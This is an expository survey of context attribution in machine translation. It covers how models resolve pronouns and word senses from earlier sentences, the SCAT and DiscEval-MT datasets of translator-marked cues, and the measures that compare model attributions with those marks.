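# Comparing context attributions in machine translation with the cues that human translators mark

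## How a translation model uses earlier sentences, and what it means to explain its choice

Context-aware machine translation systems receive the surrounding sentences as well as the sentence they are translating. Some words have no single correct translation without that context. English "it" is the standard example. French has no neuter pronoun, so a translator must choose "il" or "elle" to match the grammatical gender of the antecedent, the noun that "it" stands for, which is often in an earlier sentence. Researchers want to know whether the system produces the right pronoun and which earlier words led to it. To identify those words, they use attribution methods, which score each input word for its contribution to a prediction, and compare the scores with the words that human translators marked as decisive.

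*Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* (Yin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from film and television subtitles. The question "Have we got her report?" comes just before the answer "Yes, it's in the infirmary already." The French for "report" is "rapport", a masculine noun, so the answer should begin "Oui, il est". A model given the preceding sentences as input produced "Oui, elle est" instead. The context contained the noun that determines the pronoun's gender, along with some feminine words that refer to a person, "her" in the English and "la" in the French. The wrong pronoun alone doesn't show whether those feminine words caused the mistake.

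### Attaching the previous sentences

Neural translation systems mostly have two parts. An encoder turns the source text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), into a sequence of vectors. A decoder then produces the translation one token at a time. A sentence-level model does this for each sentence in isolation, and the probability it assigns to a target sentence $y$ of $n$ tokens, given the source sentence $x$, is

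$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The word "report" appears nowhere in this formula when $x$ is only the answer about the infirmary.

Document-level models, also called context-aware models, add the missing terms. Lopes, Farajian and colleagues (2020), in *Document-level Neural MT*, write the probability of the $k$-th sentence of a document as

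$$p(y^{(k)} \mid x^{(k)}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t^{(k)} \mid y_{<t}^{(k)}, X, Y^{(<k)})$$

where $X$ is the set of source sentences in the document and $Y^{(<k)}$ the set of translations that the model has already produced. The preceding sentences in the original language are the source context, and their translations are the target context. Real systems usually get a few sentences of each and not the whole document.

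The correct translation of a word can depend on the target context, meaning the translation of the earlier sentences. *Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation* (Bawden, Sennrich and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one speaker hates flies and another offers to kill "it". The French pronoun must be "la" if "flies" was translated as the feminine "mouches", and "le" if it was translated as the masculine "moucherons". The English is the same in both cases, so the pronoun can only be chosen from the earlier French.

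The simplest way to supply context is to change the data rather than the model. In *Neural Machine Translation with Extended Context*, Tiedemann and Scherrer (2017) joined each German subtitle to the one before it, with a special break token between them, and trained an ordinary model on the longer strings. Their first version, now often called 2to1, extends only the source, so the decoder still writes just the current sentence. Their second, 2to2, extends both the source and the target. For the infirmary example, a 2to2 encoder would receive the question, a break token and the answer. The decoder would write the French question, a break token and the French answer, and the user would keep only the part after the break. The decoder would therefore have already written "rapport" when it reached the pronoun.

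Other designs give the context a separate encoder, or store the decoder's earlier states in a memory that the model can query when translating later sentences. Concatenation has performed well against these designs, and much of what follows relies on two studies that used it. Yin and colleagues attached the five previous source and target sentences. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, trained their models with zero to four previous sentences, so that the same model could also translate without context.

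### Attention and its three places

Attention is the mechanism by which information from one token reaches another. For each position $i$ that needs information, the model computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for every token $j$ it may draw on, and then takes the weighted average

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the vector for token $j$. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so one can read them as proportions. The model computes them afresh for every input. This makes them an obvious first place to look for an explanation: if the weight on "report" is large when the pronoun comes out, perhaps "report" is the reason.

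An encoder-decoder Transformer, the architecture behind the models of 2021 and 2023, has attention in three places. Encoder self-attention works within the source text, so the vector for "it" can include information from "report". Decoder cross-attention lets the decoder use the encoder's vectors for the current and earlier English sentences when it produces the pronoun. Decoder self-attention lets it use the earlier part of the translation, including "rapport". Information from the English antecedent can therefore reach the French pronoun both directly, through cross-attention to "report", and indirectly, through the vector for "it".

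For each of these kinds of attention, the standard small configuration, which Lopes and colleagues used, has six layers with eight heads per layer, and every head computes its own weights. That makes 48 heads of each kind, or 144 in all. Measuring how much attention the model gives to "rapport" therefore requires choosing a layer and a head, or a way of averaging over them.

In an early study of such weights, Tiedemann and Scherrer computed the share of each English output word's attention that went to the previous subtitle. They used an older recurrent model with a single attention mechanism and only source context. The share averaged 4.9 percent, but was 10.0 percent for "it" and 12.9 percent for "she", which fits the idea that pronouns need context. However, "yes" and "yeah" were near the top of the list with about 26 percent, though their translation seldom depends on the previous sentence.

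Decoder-only language models, such as the GPT and Llama families, have no separate encoder. The instruction, the context, the source sentence and the translation so far form one sequence, and each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. These models use only self-attention. The same heads can carry information from both "report" and "rapport" to the pronoun, and the source and target context are different parts of a single input.

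### Contrastive evaluation

Ordinary quality scores are a poor measure of whether a model uses context. BLEU, the most common one, measures overlap with a reference translation, so a wrong pronoun has little effect on it because it may change only one word in a sentence. On a test set of English–French talks, Lopes and colleagues measured a BLEU of 40.92 for a sentence-level model and 40.57 for a 2to2 model, although the 2to2 model was much better at translating pronouns that depend on the previous sentence.

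In contrastive evaluation, which *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (2023) calls the dominant way of testing such phenomena, the model scores translations it is given instead of producing its own. The tester takes a correct translation, the reference, and makes one or more copies, each with one minimal error. In an example from *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018), a sentence mentions a bat, which in German is the feminine noun "Fledermaus". The translation of the next sentence, "It could get tangled in your hair", must therefore begin with "Sie", and the two wrong copies begin with "Er" and "Es". A translation model can assign a probability to any target sentence, so the tester has it score all three. The decision counts as correct only if the reference gets a higher probability than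 every wrong copy, and accuracy is the share of correct decisions.

This test is precise and needs few resources, but it supports only a narrow conclusion. As Müller and colleagues point out, a model may rank the right sentence above the wrong one and still produce a sentence that matches neither when it translates freely. The test also supplies the reference translation as target context, whereas in use the model has to work from its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

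Three collections of such examples recur in this literature.

- Bawden and colleagues wrote two English–French sets by hand, each of 200 pairs, one for pronouns and one for word choice (coherence and cohesion). They balanced both so that a model without context scores exactly 50 percent. Later papers call the collection DiscEval-MT.
- ContraPro, the English–German set of Müller and colleagues, has 12,000 subtitle examples of "it", with 4,000 each for "er", "sie" and "es".
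- Lopes and colleagues made an English–French counterpart of 14,000 examples, with 3,500 each for "il", "elle", "ils" and "elles".

Lopes and colleagues also ran the same kinds of model on all of them, with these accuracies in percent:

| Test set | Sentence-level | 2to1 | 2to2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bawden and colleagues, pronouns | 50.0 | 50.0 | 82.5 |
| Bawden and colleagues, word choice | 50.0 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
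| ContraPro (English–German) | 45.0 | 48.0 | 70.8 |
| Lopes and colleagues (English–French) | 79.7 | 80.9 | 83.2 |

Source context alone helps very little here. Nearly all of the gain on pronouns comes from target-side context, as the example of the flies would suggest.

In the last row, a sentence-level model reaches 79.7 percent on the large French set, which is high for a test of context. Lopes and colleagues suggest this may be because the antecedent is in the same sentence as the pronoun in 5,986 of the 14,000 examples. The same is true of 2,400 of ContraPro's 12,000 examples. On ContraPro, the sentence-level model was also strongly biased toward "es". It was right on 91.9 percent of the "es" cases, but on only 22.9 percent of those with "sie" and 20.2 percent of those with "er". In the training data of Müller and colleagues, "it" lined up with "es" about four times as often as with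 "sie", so "es" is a good guess for a model that can't see the antecedent.

### How well current language models do

These numbers come from small models, and the state of the art has since improved a lot. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025) tested twelve language models on DiscEval-MT. They used half of each set to develop their prompts and kept the other half for the final test. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, chose the right translation in 97 percent of the pronoun cases and 96 percent of the word-choice cases. The word-choice result is more striking, given the 55 percent in the table above.

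The results are not directly comparable with those of older work, because Ataee and colleagues showed the model both candidates and asked it to name the better one, whereas the earlier studies compared probabilities. Each test half also has only 100 items, and the same model and prompt got 88 percent of the pronouns right on the development half, so the second digit of the score is not very reliable. The test sets have been freely available for years, and some of these models may have been trained on them. Still, the gap is too wide for these details to account for all of it.

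Size and training matter a great deal among the twelve models. Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), scored 50 percent on pronouns with the reasoning prompt, which is chance. Phi-4, with 14.7 billion, scored between 87 and 92 percent on the test half, depending on the prompt. Reasoning did not help every model, and GPT-4 fell from 94 to 88 percent on the pronoun test with the reasoning prompt. *Beyond the Sentence*, a survey of the wider literature by Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2025), also found commercial models ahead of open ones in context-aware translation.

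The twelve models date from 2023 to early 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The attribution studies of 2021 and 2023 used encoder-decoder models with well under a billion parameters. Their findings about which words a model relies on come from systems that often got the pronoun wrong.

### Attribution, rationale, plausibility, faithfulness

Accuracy doesn't show which words led the model to a right answer. In the infirmary example, "rapport" is a supporting cue, a word in the context that justifies one translation of an ambiguous word over another. A supporting cue that a human annotator has highlighted is a marked cue. We still need to find out whether the model used "rapport" to choose "il".

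An attribution method gives each input token a score for its contribution to a particular prediction. The scores can be attention weights, or gradients, which measure how strongly the probability of "il" responds to a tiny change in a token's vector. They can also come from deleting a token and recording how far the probability moves. These methods can give different scores for the same prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats any such map of scores as a claim, which can be false, that some parts of the input mattered more than others.

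A rationale is the set of input words given as the reason for a decision. A translator who highlights "son rapport" has given one. An attribution method produces one too, once a rule has selected the tokens with high enough scores. Explaining a translation is more complicated than explaining why a film review was classified as good or bad, which is a single decision. Sarti and colleagues observe that a model that generates text makes a prediction at every token, so one could extract a rationale for each, and that the earlier sentences are irrelevant to many of these predictions.

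Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two standards for judging a model's rationale: plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, and would even make better decisions with the system's help, since a highlighted comma is a good sign of an error. But the highlighting is unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

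Researchers don't agree on terms for plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg list "persuasiveness" among the names for plausibility and "fidelity" among those for faithfulness, and Sarti and colleagues avoid the word "faithfulness" because others use it ambiguously. In the studies of translation, plausibility means the agreement between a model's rationale and the cues that translators marked as deciding their choice. Measuring it requires many marked examples, and Yin and colleagues collected about 14,000 in a dataset called SCAT (Supporting Context for Ambiguous Translations).

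## What translators mark when context decides a translation

Yin and colleagues collected SCAT by showing professional translators two French versions of a sentence and asking which was right and which words had helped them decide. They hired 20 translators through the freelancing site Upwork, all native speakers of English or French with job success rates above 90 percent on the site.

Each item consisted of an English sentence with an ambiguous word and two French translations that differed in how they translated that word. The translator picked one translation, highlighted the words that helped them choose, and reported being "not at all", "somewhat" or "very" confident. When several words would each have been enough to decide, translators had instructions to mark only the most salient ones, so an unmarked word in SCAT may still be a good supporting cue.

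Each item had one of five levels of context, written as the number of previous English sentences plus the number of previous French ones: 0+0, 1+0, 0+1, 1+1 or 5+5. The French context came from the existing subtitles. At level 0+1, a translator working on the infirmary example would see "rapport" in the French question but not "report" in the English one.

### Pronouns and word senses

SCAT consists of the study's pronoun examples, which came from the 14,000-item test set of Lopes and colleagues. Yin and colleagues also ran the same study on word senses, to see whether translators use context the same way when the ambiguity is about meaning rather than gender.

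The researchers built their own word-sense examples because the existing sets had at most one sentence of context. They used software to align the words of English and French subtitles, then looked for English words with at least two French translations that each occurred 50 times or more. They dropped words with one dominant translation. This left 394 groups, and they kept 201 after checking them by hand.

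In 137 of these groups the French words differ in meaning. "Nail", for instance, is "clou" for the metal kind and "ongle" for the kind on a finger. The other 64 groups contain near-synonyms, such as "erreurs" and "fautes" for "mistakes". Either synonym might be fine in isolation, so the researchers kept only examples where the French word had already appeared in the previous five sentences and a translator should repeat it for consistency.

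### Size and quality control

SCAT contains 19,372 annotations of the 14,000 pronoun examples. About 65 percent of the annotations (12,616) are at the 5+5 level, and each of the other levels has between 1,616 and 1,742. According to the study's description, 20 translators received 400 examples each, which would produce only 8,000 annotations, so much of the 5+5 data must come from work beyond that first batch.

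To check quality, Yin et al. had eight colleagues with native or bilingual command of both languages annotate 100 examples, then gave every hired translator the same examples at the start. They discarded a translator's submission if it had several wrong answers on examples the colleagues had answered correctly, or if the translator had highlighted words that the colleagues had not selected and that had little to do with the ambiguous word.

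### How much context helps

The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each level, and the percentage for which the translator was "not at all" confident.

| Answers | 0+0 | 1+0 | 0+1 | 1+1 | 5+5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns: correct | 78.4 | 90.6 | 93.0 | 93.6 | 95.9 |
| Pronouns: not confident | 27.0 | 13.2 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Word senses: correct | 88.7 | 88.7 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
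| Word senses: not confident | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

For pronouns, a single previous sentence in either language removes more than half of the errors. The French sentence helps more than the English one, and adding the English sentence to the French one gives no significant further gain. With five sentences of each, translators are wrong about 4 percent of the time. (Over all 12,616 annotations at this level, including those missing from the table's comparison, accuracy is 97.2 percent.)

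Seeing the antecedent matters even more than the number of sentences. The antecedent appeared somewhere in the text for 72.4 percent of the examples. Translators were right 96.0 percent of the time when they could see it and 75.4 percent of the time when they couldn't. The share of zero-confidence answers rose from 3.3 percent when it was visible to 33.8 percent when it wasn't. Extra sentences probably help mostly by bringing the antecedent into view.

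Still, 75.4 percent is much better than guessing. The test set has equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, so someone who always chose the masculine would be right about half the time, assuming the examples without an antecedent are similarly balanced. Translators must have had other information. Other pronouns and determiners in the French sentence can reveal the gender, and so can an adjective or participle that agrees with the pronoun, if the wrong version changes only the pronoun.

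Context made almost no difference for word senses. Accuracy stayed between 87.1 and 88.7 percent at every level of context, and few translators lacked confidence even with none. This is probably because the rest of the sentence usually settles the meaning. In one example, "charm" could be "charme" (appeal) or "porte-bonheur" (a lucky object), but the sentence compares the charm with someone's frankness, which rules out the lucky object.

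However, the dataset may be partly responsible for this result. Yin and colleagues found that some examples were misaligned, so their "previous sentences" did not come before the sentence in question and could not help. The flat line is also a bit suspicious because, in the synonym groups, the earlier French contains the word to repeat, so accuracy on those examples should have risen at 5+5. Either there were too few of them to affect the average, or the translators didn't feel they had to repeat the earlier word. I would conclude only that word senses rarely depended on earlier sentences in these examples, not that they rarely do in general.

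Translators also tended to be confident, and to agree with one another, when they were wrong. Yin and colleagues attribute this to translators defaulting to the masculine pronoun or the most common sense of a word. Language models also tend to do this, so a person and a model can give the same answer without either using the context.

### Which words they marked

With the full 5+5 context, translators mostly marked French words. The next table, calculated from Yin and colleagues' counts, shows the percentage of pronoun annotations with at least one highlighted word in each part of the text.

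| Context | Current English sentence | Current French sentence | Earlier English | Earlier French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0+0 | 56 | 60 | – | – |
| 1+0 | 39 | 56 | 31 | – |
| 0+1 | 34 | 56 | – | 37 |
| 1+1 | 31 | 55 | 13 | 41 |
| 5+5 | 9 | 49 | 6 | 48 |

With no previous sentences, translators marked the two languages about equally often. At 5+5, they marked something in the earlier French about eight times as often as in the earlier English. This makes sense for a choice about gender, because only the French antecedent shows the gender, as in the example of the flies.

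The antecedent was also the word translators marked most often. Yin and colleagues used an automatic parser to find how each marked word related to the pronoun, and counted 5,150 marked antecedents, three quarters of them in French. Determiners came next with 1,881, again mostly in French, where words like "le" and "la" show gender.

Their breakdown by part of speech is less reliable. It has 4,056 proper nouns marked in French and only 136 in English, although names are usually the same in both languages. The software probably mislabelled many ordinary French words as names.

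For word senses, translators instead preferred cues in the English, marking 3,340 nouns there and 937 in the French. They seldom marked anything outside the current sentence. The useful information is how the English sentence uses the word, and the French does not show that any better.

### How far the translators agreed

On the 100 shared examples, translators agreed on the answer 91.0 percent of the time for pronouns and 85.9 percent for word senses. Two people guessing between two options would agree half the time by chance, and the free-marginal kappa statistic corrects for this. For pronouns it is

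$$\kappa = \frac{0.910 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.82$$

and for word senses it is 0.72. Both values indicate substantial agreement.

They agreed much less on which words to mark. Yin and colleagues compared the marks of each pair of translators who had seen the same context, using the F1 score. If one translator marks the set of words $A$ and the other marks $B$, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

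which is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they share no word. The average was 0.52 for pronouns and 0.46 for word senses, with a standard deviation of 0.12 in both cases.

One published example shows how such a score can arise. A speaker talks about celebrities, in French "ces vedettes, elles", and the next sentence needs a plural pronoun for them. "Vedettes" is feminine, so the pronoun is "elles". The translator marked "ces", "vedettes" and the earlier "elles". If a colleague had marked only "vedettes", the two would have agreed on the pronoun and the main reason for it, but with one shared word and four marks in total, their F1 would have been only 0.5. If the colleague had marked only the earlier "elles" and the first translator only "vedettes", their F1 would have been 0, although either word is enough to decide the gender.

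Yin and colleagues describe the agreement on marked words as high, and it is far above what random highlighting would produce, since translators choose a few words out of dozens. But it is low for marks that later studies treat as the correct answer. An attribution method that reproduced one professional's marks exactly would score only about 0.52 on average against another's. The quality control may have raised the figure, because it removed submissions with odd highlights. The average also pools all five context levels, so agreement might differ at 5+5, the level that Yin and colleagues used to train and test models.

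Most SCAT examples have only one annotation. The dataset has 19,372 annotations for 14,000 examples, so at most 5,372 examples can have more than one, and at least 8,628 have exactly one. In these, the marked cue is whatever a single translator found most salient, so a low score on one of them is very weak evidence about a model's rationale. Averages over many examples are more useful, particularly for comparing two methods on the same marks, as long as the translators' individual habits don't favour one of the methods.

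### Choosing a translation is not translating

As Yin and colleagues point out, the task that produced these marks differs from ordinary translation. A translator starts with the source text and has to work out what it means before writing anything. The people in this study were given two finished French sentences and only had to choose between two words. Yin and colleagues suggest that translators may pay more attention to the source when translating and more to the target when choosing.

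This affects how to interpret the strong preference for French cues. In SCAT, both versions already expressed the meaning of the sentence, so only the gender was left to decide. Someone translating the infirmary line from scratch would first need to understand that "it" means the report, and the English question is just as useful for that as the French one. The marks show which words justify "il" over "elle", but they are weaker evidence of which words a translator reads or relies on while translating.

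A choosing task doesn't have to show the finished translation. *Using Language Models to Disambiguate Lexical Choices in Translation* (2024) showed experts only the source sentence and the candidate words in the target language, and its dataset keeps the sentences where most experts picked the word from the original translation. Hiding the translation brings the task closer to translating, though the experts still select a word instead of thinking of one. Yin and colleagues propose going further by tracking translators' eye movements as they translate, which would record where they look without asking them for reasons. However, translators may look at a word without relying on it.

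### SCAT+

Sarti and colleagues needed examples with a reliable cue in an earlier sentence, but not all 1,000 examples in the original test set were suitable. In 38 examples, the tags around the highlighted words were malformed. In several others, the automatic extraction had tagged the wrong word as the ambiguous pronoun because it matched the letters "it" inside another word, such as "hit". Many examples also had their cue in the same sentence as the pronoun, so they could not be used to test whether a model uses the preceding context.

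They filtered out these cases, checked the remaining cues by hand, and kept 250 examples, which they call SCAT+. The test set they released has 500 examples, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SCAT*, made up of these 250 and another 250 with the cue in the same sentence. Filtering also cut the training set from 11,471 examples to 6,086. Yin and colleagues trained their own models on the unfiltered set, which still contained the faulty tags.

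The card also says that the original highlights sometimes surround the ambiguous pronoun itself, which means there was no contextual information to mark. The released version removes these highlights. If the counts in the table above include them, the 49 percent for the current French sentence is too high.

In the card's worked example, a speaker has given sun and water to two plants. The next sentence is "But I gave one special attention to see if it would grow more." The French translation uses "elle" for "it", and the marked cue is "plantes", a feminine noun in the previous French sentence. The English "plants" is unmarked, and so is "une", the French for "one", a feminine word in the same sentence as the pronoun. "Une" is also good evidence for "elle", but a model that relied on it would get no credit from this mark.

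Another example shows that natural dialogue can contain conflicting cues. One speaker loathes a song that haunts her, and the other asks "How does it haunt you?" The French first calls the song "cette chanson", which is feminine, then "ce chant", which is masculine, and then returns to the feminine with "Elle me hante" ("it haunts me"). "Chanson" and the earlier "Elle" both support the correct pronoun, "elle". A model that followed the nearest noun for the song would wrongly choose the masculine.

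### Cues for DiscEval-MT

DiscEval-MT, the handwritten test set of Bawden and colleagues, originally had no marked cues. Sarti and colleagues added them to all 400 examples. They automatically identified the ambiguous words as those that differ between the correct and incorrect translations. Two annotators who knew both languages well then separately marked the cues.

The first example in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for DiscEvalMT* is about some buildings that will be finished next week, followed by "Soon they will be full of new residents". In French, "they" must become "Ils" because "bâtiments" is masculine, and the annotators marked both "buildings" and "bâtiments". For word choice, two examples share the English sentence "Hand me that bow". After a question about shooting something, "bow" means the weapon and is translated as "arc". After an offer to help with the wrapping, it means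 a ribbon and is translated as "ruban".

The annotators' cues overlapped by 97 percent for pronouns and 90 percent for word choice. SCAT's F1 of 0.52 is a different measure, but that alone can't explain so large a gap. Sarti and colleagues attribute the high agreement to how simple the examples are. Each has one short context sentence, written to contain the cue, and usually only one word worth marking. Real dialogue has several such words, as in the song example.

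DiscEval-MT and SCAT+ are both imperfect references for evaluating context attributions. The marks in DiscEval-MT are nearly unambiguous, but the text is artificial. SCAT+ has natural text, though another translator could reasonably have marked other words.

### Other languages, and marks without translators

When they made SCAT+, Sarti and colleagues knew of no other resource that marked both the context-sensitive words in a translation and the cues that resolve them. There seems to be no later resource of SCAT's size for other language pairs. The DELA corpus covers Brazilian Portuguese and has annotations for problems that depend on context, such as gender, ellipsis and reference. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) used some of DELA's travel reviews as test material. Comparing attributions with human annotations also requires marking the words that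 resolve these problems.

A much smaller English–German dataset comes close. *What Triggers my Model?* (Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems, 2025) used 60 English sentences that mention a person, such as a writer or a consumer, without revealing their gender. A translator into German usually has to choose between a masculine and a feminine noun for that person. For each sentence, 20 people had marked any words that influenced their impression of the person's gender.

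These marks differ somewhat from those in SCAT. The annotators worked with single sentences, did not choose between translations, and had no right answer to find. Their impressions of gender varied widely, with a kappa of 0.364, conventionally only "fair" agreement. To deal with this disagreement, the researchers ran one comparison with all the marks and another with only the words that at least two of the 20 people per sentence had marked. The second comparison isn't possible for most of SCAT, where each example has only one set of marks.

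Another way around the shortage is to find the cues automatically. In *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, Mohammed and Niculae (2024) used antecedents identified by coreference software, which works out which words refer to the same thing. They measured what percentage of a model's total attribution went to those antecedents when it produced the pronoun. They then repeated the measurement with the human marks for 5,961 SCAT examples whose antecedent was outside the current sentence.

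Mohammed and Niculae compared three English–French models with access to context: a sentence-level model given extra sentences it was not trained to handle, a model trained on concatenated sentences, and one with separate encoders for the context. The antecedents received 3.57, 2.59 and 0.25 percent of the attribution respectively with the automatic cues, and 1.25, 1.03 and 0.53 percent with the human marks. Both sets of cues rank the models in the same order, and Mohammed and Niculae conclude that automatic cues are a good alternative to human ones, which are expensive to collect.

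However, the concatenation model's lead over the model with separate encoders shrinks from about ten to one to about two to one. Three models are also very few for judging whether two measures rank systems alike. The comparison doesn't show how often the software and a translator would pick the same word in a given sentence. Automatic cues are available only where someone can write a rule to find them. Mohammed and Niculae limited their attribution analysis to pronouns because other phenomena had no annotated cues.

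## How agreement with the marks is scored

Mohammed and Niculae scored agreement by adding up the attribution that falls on the cue. Other researchers check how high a marked word's attribution score ranks, or turn the scores into a yes or no for each token and compare the result with the human highlights. The same attribution can get a perfect score on one measure and zero on another.

All these measures compare a human list with a model list, each with one entry for each of the $N$ tokens in the context. In the human list, $h_j = 1$ if the translator marked token $j$ and $h_j = 0$ otherwise. In the model list, $a_j$ is the score for token $j$, such as one head's attention weight from the ambiguous pronoun to that token.

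Suppose the context has ten tokens, the translator marked only the fourth, and the attention weights are

$$0.02,\ 0.05,\ 0.03,\ \mathbf{0.30},\ 0.05,\ 0.25,\ 0.05,\ 0.10,\ 0.05,\ 0.10$$

The weights sum to one. The marked token has the highest weight, but the sixth token is close behind.

### Measures that use the scores directly

Yin and colleagues used three measures. The simplest is the dot product of the two lists, which gives the total attention mass on marked tokens:

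$$\sum_j h_j\, a_j$$

In the example, the attention mass on the marked token is 0.30. A model that spread its attention evenly would score 0.10, so the marked token gets three times its even share. The even share depends on how many tokens the translator marked and how long the context is, so an attention mass means little unless it is compared with the even share.

Their second measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Yin and colleagues first turn the human marks into a distribution $\hat h$, which gives an equal share to each marked token and a tiny constant to every other token. The divergence is then

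$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat h \,\|\, a) = \sum_j \hat h_j \log \frac{\hat h_j}{a_j}$$

A lower score is better, and zero means the two distributions are identical. In the example, ignoring the tiny constants, the score is $\ln(1/0.30)$, or about 1.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Attention spread evenly would give $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats.

With one marked token, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the attention mass, so it adds no information about a single example. With several, one score can improve while the other worsens. If the translator had also marked the first token, which has a weight of 0.02, the attention mass would rise slightly to 0.32, but the divergence would worsen from 1.20 to 1.86. The formula is based on an equal split between the marked words, which is a questionable ideal when any one of them is enough to decide the gender, as in "ces vedettes, elles".

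The third measure, probes needed, is the position of the first marked token in a list of all the tokens sorted by attention, highest first. In the example, the fourth token is marked and tops the list, so one probe is needed. Only the order matters, so the result would be the same if the fourth token had received only slightly more attention than the sixth.

### Measures that need a selector

A translator's highlights are a set of words, so one can also turn the model's scores into a set and compare the two. This requires a selector, a rule for choosing which scores are high enough. Sarti and colleagues used this approach in PECoRe, their framework for finding and evaluating a model's use of context. For their main evaluation, they selected every token whose score was more than one standard deviation above the mean for that example.

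The mean in the ten-token example is 0.10 and the standard deviation is about 0.09, so the threshold is about 0.19. The selector picks the fourth and sixth tokens. Precision, the share of selected tokens that the translator marked, is 1/2. Recall, the share of marked tokens that the selector picked, is 1. Token-level F1, the score that Yin and colleagues used to compare two translators' marks, is the harmonic mean of the two:

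$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

A threshold of two standard deviations, about 0.28, would select only the fourth token and raise F1 to 1.0. Sarti and colleagues used this stricter threshold to focus on the most salient tokens when they ran PECoRe on Wikipedia text that had no human marks.

A stricter threshold can also reduce a good F1 score to zero. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to each of two marked tokens and nothing to the other eight. Its attention mass is 1.0 and its KL divergence is practically zero. The mean is still 0.10, but the standard deviation is now 0.20, so two standard deviations above the mean is exactly 0.50. Neither token is above the threshold, so the selector picks nothing and F1 is zero.

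### What "macro" F1 averages

Sarti and colleagues report macro F1 and say they use macro-averaging because human cues are sparse, but their definition doesn't specify what they average. The usual convention, described in software documentation such as Arize's *precision recall fscore*, is to compute F1 for each class and take the mean. Here the classes would be marked and unmarked tokens.

"Macro" seems more likely to mean averaging over the two classes than over examples, because averaging over examples would not deal with sparse cues. However, the commands that Sarti and colleagues published with their code include an option to average over examples.

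On this reading, the one-standard-deviation selector scores higher than 0.67, its F1 for the marked class. It leaves eight of the nine unmarked tokens unselected and misses no marked token, which gives an F1 of 0.94 for the unmarked class and a macro F1 of about 0.80.

Macro F1 also has a high baseline. A method that selected no tokens would score zero for the marked class but 0.95 for the unmarked class, giving a macro F1 of 0.47. In a long context with few marks, this baseline rises to nearly 0.50. If Sarti and colleagues did average over the two classes, a macro F1 of 0.6 would be only a modest improvement on selecting no tokens.

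### The area measure, and why the authors speak of bounds

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids the choice of a selector by trying every threshold. One common way to calculate it is

$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (R_k - R_{k-1})\, P_k$$

where $P_k$ and $R_k$ are the precision and recall of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, and $R_0 = 0$. In the example the first token on the list is the marked one, so precision and recall are both 1 immediately and the area is 1.0.

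Sarti and colleagues call macro F1 a lower bound for plausibility because it depends heavily on the selector, and a poor selector can hide good scores. They call the area an upper bound because it describes the scores as if the best selector had been used, which is unlikely in practice.

These aren't mathematical bounds. Suppose another translator had marked the sixth token instead of the fourth. This is realistic, since translators' marks in SCAT agreed with an average F1 of only 0.52. The next table shows the scores for the same ten weights against each translator's marks.

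| Measure | Needs a selector | Fourth token marked | Sixth token marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | no | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | no | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| Probes needed (lower is better) | no | 1 | 2 |
| F1, one standard deviation | yes | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Macro F1, one standard deviation | yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1, two standard deviations | yes | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Macro F1, two standard deviations | yes | 1.00 | 0.44 |
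| AUPRC | no | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With the sixth token marked, the area is 0.50, while the looser selector has an F1 of 0.67 and a macro F1 of 0.80. The supposed upper bound is therefore below the supposed lower bound, so it is safer to treat the two as different scores, one for a particular selector and one for the ranking.

The table also shows how much a single mark can affect a score. Switching from one translator's marks to the other's hardly changes attention mass, but F1 with the stricter selector falls from 1 to 0.

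### An early comparison with human judgments

In *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018) used a simpler score than any of these. They checked whether the context token with the highest attention was part of the antecedent, which is the same as checking whether one probe is enough to find it.

Their English–Russian model read the current sentence and the previous English one. Information from the previous sentence could enter only through a single attention layer, so it could affect the translation only through the weights they were studying. They averaged these weights over all heads.

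They first compared the attention with the antecedents found by CoreNLP, an automatic coreference system. For "it", the two agreed in 69 percent of cases, the same as choosing a random noun from the previous sentence and slightly less than choosing its last noun (72 percent). Most of the previous sentences had only one noun, so any rule that picks a noun would automatically be right in those cases, while the model's attention could fall on any word.

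Voita and colleagues then kept only the examples with more than one noun in the previous sentence. The table shows agreement with CoreNLP in percent.

| Way of picking the antecedent | "it" | "you" | "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention | 58 | 67 | 62 |
| Last noun | 52 | 29 | 35 |
| First noun | 36 | 63 | 56 |
| Random noun | 40 | 42 | 39 |

Attention now beats every simple rule, though only by four to six points over the best one for each pronoun.

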